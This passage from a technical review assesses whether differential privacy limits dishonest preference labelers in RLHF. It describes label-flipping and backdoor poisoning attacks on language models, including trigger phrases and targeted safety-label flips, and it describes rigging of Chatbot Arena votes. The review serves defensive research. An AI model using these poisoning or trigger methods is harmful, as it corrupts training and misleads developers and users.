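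Simulations with 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1 support this when the policy stays close to the reference. Cho and Sun score the best possible policy as 0 and a policy no better than the reference as 1. At β = 2, their method scored 0.43, compared with 1.06 for a method that added noise to both the reward model and the policy, and 4.80 for private direct preference optimization. At β = 0.5 with only 100 comparisons, their method did worse than private direct preference optimization, because a smaller β magnifies errors in the rewards.

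They also trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a public collection of conversations in which labelers picked the more helpful or less harmful reply. They left the language model, Gemma-2B-IT, unchanged and trained only a final layer that turns its internal features into a score. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the labelers' choice on new comparisons.

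| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only in the reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Noise in the reward model and the policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private direct preference optimization | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the first uses reward scores and the others use the probabilities that the trained policy gives to each reply. Cho and Sun don't report the accuracy of their reward model without noise, so the table doesn't show how much privacy lowers accuracy. But quadrupling ε raises accuracy by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the model's simplicity limits its accuracy more than the noise does.

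The guarantee covers one comparison, including its prompt and outputs. For a fixed β, Cho and Sun bound the loss in policy quality by an ordinary error of order d/n plus a privacy error of order d/(n²ε²). With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1 for each, the privacy error is a thousandth of the ordinary error, ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting ε = 0.001 for each comparison would give a labeler with 100 comparisons the same level of protection, but the privacy error would then be ten times the ordinary error.

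Re-ranking provides another protection that doesn't depend on ε. Cho and Sun sample N responses from the reference policy and return the one with the highest reward, instead of retraining the policy. A response can be returned only if it is among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the reference policy. With 32 samples, a harmful response that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts has at most a 32-in-a-million chance of being returned, even if saboteurs control every label. By comparison, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the usual policy formula allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to e^20, or nearly 500 million.

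This protection also limits what honest labelers can achieve. In one test, a user asked for a company director's phone number. The chosen response was an invented number with two or four samples and a refusal with eight or more.

### Protecting one label or one training problem

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the label of each comparison and treat the text as public. In direct preference optimization, the prompt and the two outputs fix the line along which a comparison pushes the parameters. The label affects only the strength of the push, ψ, which is 1 minus the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded pick. Reversing the label changes ψ to ψ − 1. The developer therefore has to randomize only this one number, and the method replaces it with

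- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise.

At ε = 0.5, a strength of 0.5 becomes 2.04 with 62% probability and −2.04 with 38% probability, so the average is still 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for randomized response with the correction described earlier, but the developer does the randomizing, so labelers can't skip it. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, their method did better than uncorrected randomized response, which biases the training. It also did better than two other unbiased ways of randomizing ψ, which add more noise than a two-way label requires.

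They trained on the HH-RLHF data too, and measured how often the trained models favored the labelers' choice.

| Model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.9% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Privacy therefore lowers results by 5 to 6 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and by 1 to 3 points at ε = 1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the models trained at ε = 0.5 won 40% to 49% of matchups against models trained without privacy. The method adds almost no training time and also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 65.2% at ε = 0.5.

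By contrast, clipping and adding noise to the full gradient of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an accuracy of only 55%, even at ε = 16. This method protects the text as well as the label. Cho and Sun also protected both, but they trained only a final layer and reached 59% at ε = 0.5. The number of parameters that receive noise therefore seems to matter at least as much as what the guarantee covers.

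Jiang and colleagues also tried to guess the training labels from the models' scores. They measured how much more the guesses improved on training comparisons than on new ones. The difference was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary direct preference optimization and 0.01 for the private version at ε = 0.5. So a single label detectably affects an ordinary model, and the noise removes nearly all of that effect. Jiang and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

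*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) studies training on problems with checkable answers, without preference labels. Its guarantee protects one problem together with its reference answer. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and a program checks them. If the developer clipped each response's gradient separately to a limit of C, one problem could contribute 8C, just as eight coordinated labelers can. Zhao and colleagues instead compute one gradient from all eight responses and clip that, so the problem contributes at most C.

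At ε = 8, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 85% of the improvement from ordinary training on one mathematics test and 90% on another, but only 45% on a test of everyday reasoning. On the first mathematics test, the noise level for ε = 1 reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Someone who supplies training problems could falsify the reference answers, just as a labeler could falsify comparisons. The stated ε of 8 covers adding or removing one problem. Changing an answer amounts to doing both, so ε doubles to 16, which is too weak to meaningfully limit the effect of even one false answer. With the noise set for a stated ε of 1, one false answer could change any outcome's probability by at most about 0.76. Zhao and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weaker for a person who contributes several problems.

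### Whether the tested settings restrain labelers

The table applies the earlier limits on how much false data can shift an outcome's probability. It uses the strictest setting where each preference-labeling method gave a useful result.

| Method | What ε covers | ε | Limit for one false comparison | Limit for a labeler with 100 false comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one labeler's labels | 8 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
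| Cho and Sun | One comparison, including its text | 0.5 | 0.24 | Over 0.999 |
| Jiang and colleagues | The label of one comparison | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

For a labeler who gives 100 comparisons, none of these settings is small enough for the incentive proofs to be useful. The only method that protects whole labelers needed ε = 8 to improve the summaries. The other two methods work at a much smaller ε but do not protect whole labelers. At ε = 0.001 for each label, the 161,000 comparisons that Jiang and colleagues used would contain less information than one comparison without privacy protection.

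Protection is stronger if each person gives only one comparison, as when a chatbot occasionally asks a user to choose between two answers. Protecting one label then protects one person, so the method of Jiang and colleagues would limit a lone liar's gain to 0.24 at ε = 0.5. That limit is meaningful, but it is nearly five times the limit in the running example. Because their method randomizes each label independently, one can also calculate the limit for a group directly, which is 0.56 for ten people and 0.99 for 100. A hundred people would be less than a thousandth of a dataset the size of Jiang and colleagues', so the robustness proof would offer almost no protection against even a coalition that small.

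Larger projects could use a smaller ε. In the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, the error that privacy adds depends on the number of labelers multiplied by ε. They got a useful result with 1,800 labelers at ε = 8. By that rule, a project at ε = 0.1 would need about 144,000 labelers with 50 comparisons each, or 7.2 million comparisons. A lone labeler could then gain at most 0.05 by lying.

The larger project would be no safer against a coalition that makes up a fixed share of the labelers, because the larger number of people in that share offsets the smaller ε. For a coalition of 1% of the labelers, the group-privacy factor is e^144 in both projects.

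## Poisoning experiments on private learners and on preference data

The theorems give an upper limit on the damage that false data can do. An experiment measures the damage done by one attack, and a better attack might do more. When the measured damage is below the theoretical limit, the learner may be better protected than the theorem guarantees, or the attack may just have been weak.

### Attacks on small private models

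Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private versions of logistic regression and ridge regression. In one test, the training data were 317 points on a plane, and the privacy guarantee covered a change to one point, with ε = 0.1. Altering 10 points had little effect, but in the range from 20 to 100, altering more points made the attacks more effective.

The attacks also worked on real data. With records of 310 orthopedic patients and ε = 0.1, the attacker shifted the model toward classifying ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. With 1,598 wines and ε = 1, altering the data for 100 of them (6.3%) raised the predicted quality of a bad wine.

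No attack reached the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because the limit is based only on the definition of differential privacy and doesn't account for how a particular method learns, or because the attacks weren't good enough.

Their figures support the first reason for at least one kind of attack. The attacker wanted the trained model to match a specific target, and the attack's error was half the squared distance between the two. After the attacker altered all 317 points, the average error was about 1.2, although the theorem would have allowed almost zero. Training on the same altered points without noise gave an error of 0.08, so most of the remaining error came from the noise, which the attacker could neither predict nor cancel. In another test, with 100 altered points, the attack came closer to the theorem's limit as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, which is also what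 one would expect if noise were the main obstacle.

The noise that provides this protection also pushes an honestly trained model away from its best settings. How well it works depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only needs to tip a close decision between A and B can reach the theoretical limit exactly, as the earlier example with Laplace noise showed.

### Clipping with little or no noise

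Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested the standard private training method, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. They often used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, because they wanted to know whether the method would resist poisoning without one.

Clipping alone often protected the model against a single false example, although the privacy theorems don't cover this protection. In a dataset of customers' purchases, one carefully made example caused the model to misclassify a chosen record in 47% of cases. Tight clipping without noise reduced this to 9%.

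Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker could add several false examples, and the attack succeeded in about 95% of cases or more at every clipping limit. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of false examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4, because clipped gradients that point the same way still add up. Heavier noise cut the success rate to 7% and raised the average number needed to 27.5, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters.

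Another pair of tests shows why it matters whether false examples are coordinated. Hong and colleagues trained a model to tell dresses from coats and added false examples equal to 40% of the clean data. When these were ordinary images with the wrong label, accuracy fell by 2.8%, and clipping reduced the drop to 1.1%. A stronger attack used 4,320 false examples made from three distinct images, one of which was repeated 3,970 times. Accuracy then fell by 18%, and tight clipping increased the drop to 22%. Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the repeated images look nothing like normal data, but coordinated labelers can give the same answer to many ordinary comparisons.

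*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) and *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) test private training in a different setting, federated learning, where participants train on their own devices and send updates to a shared model. A dishonest participant may be able to submit any update, while a preference labeler can only choose between two outputs. The GPT-2-large experiment described earlier used private preference training, but it corrupted labels at random.

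### How few preference labels can do damage

Most research on poisoned preference labels has used training without differential privacy. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarizes two projects from 2024. In RankPoison, a malicious annotator made the trained model write longer answers by flipping a small share of labels. In one version, the model did this only when the prompt began with a particular word. PoisonBench tested many models, and even small amounts of poisoned preference data changed their behavior. Models also reacted to variations of the trigger word that they had not seen in training, which made the hidden behavior hard to trace.

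Which labels are flipped can matter more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then flipped a small share of the labels, either at random or on the comparisons that did most to teach the model to prefer safe answers. The table shows how often their smaller model (1 billion parameters) scored the better answer higher on the safety questions of RewardBench, a public test.

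| Labels flipped | Random comparisons | Comparisons most important for safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% |

Flipping 0.5% of the labels, on comparisons the researchers chose, did far more damage than flipping 5% at random. In the three targeted cases shown, the model's score on ordinary chat questions stayed at about 89% or rose slightly, so a general quality check would not have revealed the problem. These results suggest that tests with random flips, such as the GPT-2-large experiment, can greatly understate the danger.

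Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how many of an attacker's label flips are necessary. They started with a RankPoison-style attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer, then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect on the reward model. Such a set often exists when there are many more comparisons than features in the model. A model with about 4,000 features can't fit 160,000 labels independently, which means many different sets of labels produce the same scores.

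On the HH-RLHF data, with 160,800 comparisons, the attack needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model. Part of this reduction came from accepting a smaller effect on answer length. With one model, answers were 27% longer than normal instead of 55%, and with another, 127% longer instead of 163%. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, the attack needed 8% to 13% fewer flips, and its effect was not consistently smaller. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which is fewer than the number of features in some of the models, the attack needed no fewer flips.

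A developer who uses an existing attack to estimate how many false labels are safe may therefore set the number too high. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, if the features stay fixed during training, adding features can't reduce the number of false labels the attack needs and may increase it. A developer who uses few features to keep the privacy noise small may therefore make the model easier to poison with a few labels.

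### Who can reach the important labels

In the last two experiments, the attacker can flip any label in the dataset. Someone who breaks into the developer's database might be able to do this, but labelers control only the labels on the comparisons they receive.

The 0.5% of labels in the test by Shi and colleagues is about 510 comparisons. If 1,020 labelers each received 100 comparisons at random, these 510 important comparisons would be spread among about 400 people, and ten labelers acting together would have only about five of them. Six labelers who reversed all their answers would flip 600 labels, but these would be a random mix of comparisons. In the experiment, random flips on that scale caused no measurable harm to the safety score.

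The user-level privacy guarantee depends on k, the number of people whose data an attacker changes. Six labelers who flip 600 of their own labels count as k = 6, while an intruder who flips the 510 most important labels counts as k = 400 because those labels come from 400 people. At ε = 0.1, the six labelers can shift any outcome's probability by at most 0.26, but the guarantee places no useful limit on the intruder. Secure storage is a better defense against an intruder.

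Randomly assigning comparisons to labelers also protects the developer, without reducing accuracy. This protection fails if labelers can choose their comparisons, for instance by skipping tasks until a political question appears. Ordinary users who write their own prompts have even more control over what they compare.

### Whether the count or the share matters

The privacy guarantee depends on the number of dishonest labelers, k, regardless of the size of the dataset. In some experiments and proofs about poisoning, attackers need a fixed number of false examples, while in others they need a fixed share of the data. Which one they need seems to depend on whether honest data contradict the attack.

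When many honest labels concern the same question, an attack's success depends on the share of labels it flips. If 60% of labels favor A over B, an attacker who wants B to win has to flip just over 10% of all the labels, or about 100 out of 1,000 and 100,000 out of a million.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a general result that implies the same thing. They study direct preference optimization for policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. In this setting, flipping a label always changes the training gradient by the same amount, whatever the current policy is. If no output's feature list has a length of more than 1, then

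number of flips ≥ G/(2β),

where G is the length of the gradient that the honest data would produce at the attacker's target policy. It measures how strongly the honest labels pull the policy away from that target. This pull is a sum over all comparisons, so ten times as much similar data makes G about ten times as large, and the attacker needs at least ten times as many flips. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons, instead of flipping labels, needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

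They also give conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed. If one flip can change the gradient by at most B, then K flips can change it by at most

B · √(K + μK(K − 1)),

where μ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two most similar comparisons push in the same or opposite directions. If every comparison pushes in an unrelated direction, μ is 0 and 100 flips have at most 10 times the effect of one. With μ at 0.1 the limit is 33 times, and with μ at 1 it is 100 times. Near-duplicate comparisons therefore weaken the guarantee. Unlike differential privacy, this guarantee needs no noise, but it applies to one target policy at a time and doesn't cover neural networks trained in full.

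In an experiment on 50 comparisons of answers from a public dataset, flipping seven labels noticeably changed the policy. The researchers first chose which seven labels to flip, used the resulting policy as the target, and then checked whether their methods could find the same seven. The test shows that an attacker can find effective flips efficiently, but not that seven flips can produce any policy an attacker might want.

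For hidden behaviors, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents needed can stay about the same as the training set grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. In every model, 250 such documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

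The number of false examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. A plausible reason is that clean data hardly ever contain the trigger, so the false examples provide nearly all the evidence about what to do when it appears, however large the dataset is. In one set of tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behavior.

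More clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists from a copy without those instructions, using prompts with other names or none. A model trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

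Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone can't show whether German goes with the name or with the task, and clean lists rule out the task. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects with other kinds of data, including examples of cheating on tests, where adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 7% to 16% under one instruction. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary. In a test with old-fashioned bird names, the effect almost vanished when they used 100 poisoned examples instead of 600.

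Neither Souly and colleagues nor Clarke and colleagues tested preference labelers. Their attackers supplied whole training examples, while a hired annotator can only pick between outputs. But an annotator could still label honestly except when a prompt mentions a certain company or politician. If few other labelers see such prompts, few honest labels would contradict the false ones.

Clarke and colleagues' result also suggests that developers can miss an attack if they check each labeler's data separately. A batch of labels might do nothing when tested alone but still plant a behavior when combined with everyone else's. Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its definition compares complete datasets and its guarantee holds whatever the other labelers contribute.

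The guarantee is therefore best suited to attacks that need a fixed number of false examples. Suppose 250 false comparisons were enough to plant a behavior that honest labels would produce once in a million training runs. Three labelers with 100 comparisons each could supply them, but user-level protection with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 would let them raise the chance to at most 1.35 in a million. If 250 people supplied one false comparison each, the limit would exceed 100%, so the guarantee would offer no protection. The same is true for three labelers at ε = 8, the setting that Zhang and colleagues needed to improve their summaries.

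A larger dataset allows a smaller ε, which also helps here. With ten times as many labelers and ε = 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten coordinated labelers could shift an outcome's probability by at most 0.05 instead of 0.39. Extra clean data gave no such protection in the ordinary training that Souly and colleagues studied.

### Defenses that model false labels directly

Some methods try to identify false labels instead of hiding each person's influence with noise. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M, which gives every comparison its own error term, e. The probability of a recorded pick becomes

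σ(r(picked) − r(rejected) + e).

The error term is 0 for an ordinary label and positive for one that the scores can't explain. The developer fits the scores and error terms together, with a penalty of λ · |e| on each comparison to keep most of the error terms at 0. For given scores, the best value is

e = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(picked) − r(rejected)), 0).

By this formula, R3M is a form of clipping that limits each label's influence on the scores separately, to at most λ. In ordinary training, that influence can approach 1.

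Whether this helps against a coalition depends on how much the honest labelers agree. For a single pair of outputs with λ = 0.1, if 90% of labels favor A, ordinary training predicts that A wins 90% of the time, and R3M predicts 99%. If a coalition flips enough labels to reduce A's share to 70%, the ordinary prediction falls to 70%, but R3M's falls only to 96%.

When labels are almost evenly split, R3M makes the coalition more powerful. If 51% of labels favor A, ordinary training scores A 0.04 higher than B. Under R3M, every label has the same influence of 0.1 until one output is far ahead, so even a small majority produces a gap of 2.2. Flipping 2% of the labels reverses this gap, a change of 4.5 compared with 0.08 in ordinary training. A median has a similar weakness when the split is close.

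Bukharin and colleagues' proof lets the errors be deliberate and arbitrary up to a fixed size, so it doesn't exclude coordination. But it requires the number of false labels to grow more slowly than the dataset. The squared error in the rewards is at most of order

(s + d)/n,

where s is the number of false labels, d is the number of possible combinations of prompt and output, and n is the number of comparisons. A coalition that always supplies 10% of the labels keeps s/n at 0.1 however much data the developer collects. The proof also uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1, at which every fitted error term is 0. Its guarantee therefore describes ordinary training with bounded scores, and the case for R3M's error terms rests on the experiments.

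Those experiments show modest improvements. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on two public preference datasets and had Claude 3 compare its answers with the ones it gave before preference training. R3M raised the win rate from 60% to 64% for dialogue and from 58% to 62% for summaries. It marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as likely errors, and Claude 3 disagreed with the marked labels more often than with the rest.

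They also trained simulated robots on artificial comparisons and flipped those where one movement was most clearly better, which resembles sabotage more than random flips do. With about 6% of the comparisons flipped, ordinary training worked well for two of the three robots, and R3M made little difference. With about 25% flipped, R3M did better than ordinary training but reached only 16% to 26% of the performance possible with the true rewards.

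Shi and colleagues' ranking of comparisons can also serve as a defense. Removing the 4% of comparisons that seemed to contribute least to safety raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3% to 94.2%. However, the method learns what counts as safe partly from the labels, so a large coalition might corrupt the ranking too.

Neither defense uses information about who gave each label. R3M treats 100 false labels from one account the same as 100 unrelated mistakes. The user-level method of Zhang and colleagues groups labels by person, but none of the experiments described here tests coordinated labelers against a reward model with user-level privacy.

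Such a test would have to give each labeler a fixed set of comparisons and let groups of different sizes coordinate their answers with full knowledge of the training method. It would also need many training runs, because the guarantee concerns probabilities. Detecting a shift of 0.05 in the probability of an outcome near 50% would take about 800 runs with honest labels and 800 with false ones. That is practical for a small reward model on top of a fixed language model, but very expensive for a large one.

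## Observations of real labeling and voting systems

The proofs bound the damage that k dishonest labelers can do, but a developer also needs to know how large k is likely to be. This number is hard to observe because a false label looks the same as an honest minority opinion. Studies of labeling data mostly measure carelessness and inconsistency. Public leaderboards, where anyone can vote on which AI model gave the better answer, are closer to deliberate manipulation, although researchers have mostly simulated the attacks.

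### How developers collect and check preferences

*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) surveyed 14 text-to-image models. No developer in the survey reported using RLHF before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 used it. The preference data come largely from crowdsourcing. Labeling platforms test workers with questions that have known answers and give each worker a trust score.

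Duan and colleagues study what an attacker could do from inside this workforce. They describe the attacker's access as an assumption that no one can verify.

The platforms' checks are better at catching careless workers than partisan ones, who can answer the test questions honestly and lie on the rest. Neither check limits how much of the data one person supplies, so neither can substitute for a user-level guarantee.

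One of the attacks that Duan and colleagues test works even when every labeler is honest. The attacker submits pairs of images for other people to judge. One image in each pair looks better, but the attacker has subtly altered it so that the reward model's image encoder encodes it like a picture of something else. Labelers pick the better-looking image, and the reward model learns to favor that hidden concept. Testing the labelers can't reveal the attack, because they answer honestly. Label-only differential privacy doesn't cover it either, because the attacker changes the images, not the labels.

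### Unstable answers that resemble lies

Honest labelers contradict themselves so often that a good deal of lying could go unnoticed. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted how often one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, and in 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were.

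One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

The PluriHarms total overstates the problem because some of the similar prompts differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Among prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. An otherwise consistent labeler who lied at random in a tenth of their yes-or-no answers would contradict themselves on about 18% of repeated questions. A developer who looked only at contradictions could hardly distinguish that labeler from the ones in PluriHarms.

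Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to identical answers. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to measurement problems such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Their scheme has no category for deliberate lies, so it can't measure how common lying is.

Inattention could explain much of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions vary with the content and wording of the question, and persist among people who pass attention checks.

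Removing erratic labelers can change the result substantially. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward permissiveness. Random answers could produce the same pattern if most prompts are harmful, because random scores average about 50. The filter would not remove a labeler who consistently favors one side.

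### Ordinary users as labelers

Developers have fewer ways to check the people who use their products. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that when ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two answers, the developer can't insert test questions, because users write their own prompts, and can't require anyone to answer the same question twice.

They propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If p is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user picks it with probability

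1/2 + η · (p − 1/2),

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who chooses carefully. If p is 60%, a careful user picks the stronger model about 60 times in 100 and a random clicker about 50 times, with chance variation of about 5 either way. The developer estimates η from each user's record and discards the labels of inattentive users.

The method needs a reliable value for p. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if p is 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) if everyone prefers the stronger model (p = 100%). Cai and Li suggest estimating the average p from a few tens of comparisons judged by experts. With 50 comparisons, the estimate would typically be off by 7 percentage points, which is most of the gap between a careful user and one who clicks at random.

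The formula also doesn't account for lying. Someone who deliberately picks the worse answer looks like someone clicking at random, as does an honest user who prefers the weaker model's style, while a user who lies only on rare topics looks attentive.

Careless labeling makes manipulation easier even when it favors neither side, because it narrows the margin. In the earlier example where 600 of 1,000 labelers prefer A, a coalition must flip just over 100 labels to make B win. If half of the labelers choose at random instead, A's expected total falls to 550, and just over 50 flips are enough.

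### How few votes can decide a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then uses the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model, much as a developer fits a reward model to labels.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the smallest sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. The search can miss smaller sets, so the true minimums may be lower than those in the table.

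| Ranking | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

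In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a leading model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This fits the earlier point that surprising labels have the most influence under the Bradley–Terry model.

A close contest at the top is enough to make a ranking this fragile, even if nobody cheats. By the same test, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games would change the top team in an NBA ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which makes a near tie less likely.

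Differential privacy suits this problem well. If a leaderboard were differentially private with ε = 0.1 for adding or removing one vote, removing any two votes would change a model's chance of coming first by less than 10 percentage points. The added noise would sometimes put the wrong model first, but an exact ranking decided by two votes isn't much more trustworthy.

### Simulated vote rigging

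Deliberate rigging takes far more than two votes, because an attacker can't choose which past votes to erase. The attacker also has to recognize the target model's answers, since the site hides the models' names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple program that identifies the model from the words in an answer. With well-chosen prompts, it was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

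The researchers then simulated attacks using Chatbot Arena's past votes. Their attacker votes only when one of the two models seems to be the target, and otherwise moves on to another prompt.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

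The model in the first row already had about 20,000 votes. New models may be easier targets because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires only 1,000 votes before a public model appears on the leaderboard, though most collect more.

Without defenses, an attacker's main expense would be about $440 to build the recognition program. The researchers recommend logins, limits on each account's activity and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. They also suggest ignoring or discounting votes on repeated prompts. An attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt each time, at about $2.20, so moving from second to first would cost about $99,000.

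Per-account limits help only if accounts are expensive. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the same attack would need 450 accounts. These would cost at most $225 at the black-market prices Cao and colleagues quoted for phone-verified accounts. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 per account would offer no useful protection against a group that size.

A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns, but attackers can blend in by following the public ranking whenever their target isn't involved. The researchers propose adding a little noise to the published scores, so that anyone who copies the ranking also copies its errors. More noise exposes more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate. Unlike the noise in differential privacy, this noise doesn't limit what an undetected attacker can achieve.

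*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more efficient attack that uses every vote, including those on other models. A model's Bradley–Terry score depends on which opponents it has beaten, so voting against a model that a rival often beats also lowers the rival's score.

In a simulation by Min and colleagues, 20,000 false votes, equal to about 1.2% of the past votes, raised a model by about ten places on average. Voting only on the target model raised it by four. They state that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but their main tests use 20,000 and assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering.

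The defenses tested helped only partly. One discards any vote against a model that past results give more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places, and the rule also discards honest votes for the weaker model. Another defense looks for suspicious accounts. When the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker's gain in rank shrank by less than 15%.

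### What platforms have detected

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, activity limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and the operators were adding logins and more CAPTCHAs.

The statement is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a detector that catches one attacker in five would miss all three of three independent attackers about half the time. People also have a financial reason to try. Struct's *which company has best ai model end of 2025* shows a betting market with $6 million in trading volume that paid out according to which company led the Arena ranking on December 31, 2025.

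In the best-documented case of gaming, Meta customized an experimental version of its Llama 4 model to appeal to human voters. Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version and changed its policies. Limiting each voter's influence would not have helped, because the voters were honestly reporting what they liked.

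Leaderboard voters also have more control than hired labelers over what they judge. They write their own prompts and can skip any comparison that doesn't serve their purpose, but an employer would notice a labeler who skipped 98% of the work. Hired labelers also often compare two answers from the same model, so recognizing the model wouldn't help them favor it.

In other ways, manipulation is easier for hired labelers. A partisan labeler can tell which answer favors their side just by reading them. Colleagues at one contractor can agree on their answers without creating fake accounts, so logins and CAPTCHAs would not stop them. We therefore can't infer from the number of votes needed to rig a leaderboard how many labelers it would take to corrupt a reward model.

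Researchers could test Chatbot Arena because it released many of its votes. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat their preference data as a competitive advantage, so outsiders usually can't run the same tests on reward models. A developer could run such a test internally by removing all the labels from one person or one contractor, retraining, and measuring how much the policy changes. This would show who has a lot of influence, but not whether they used it honestly.
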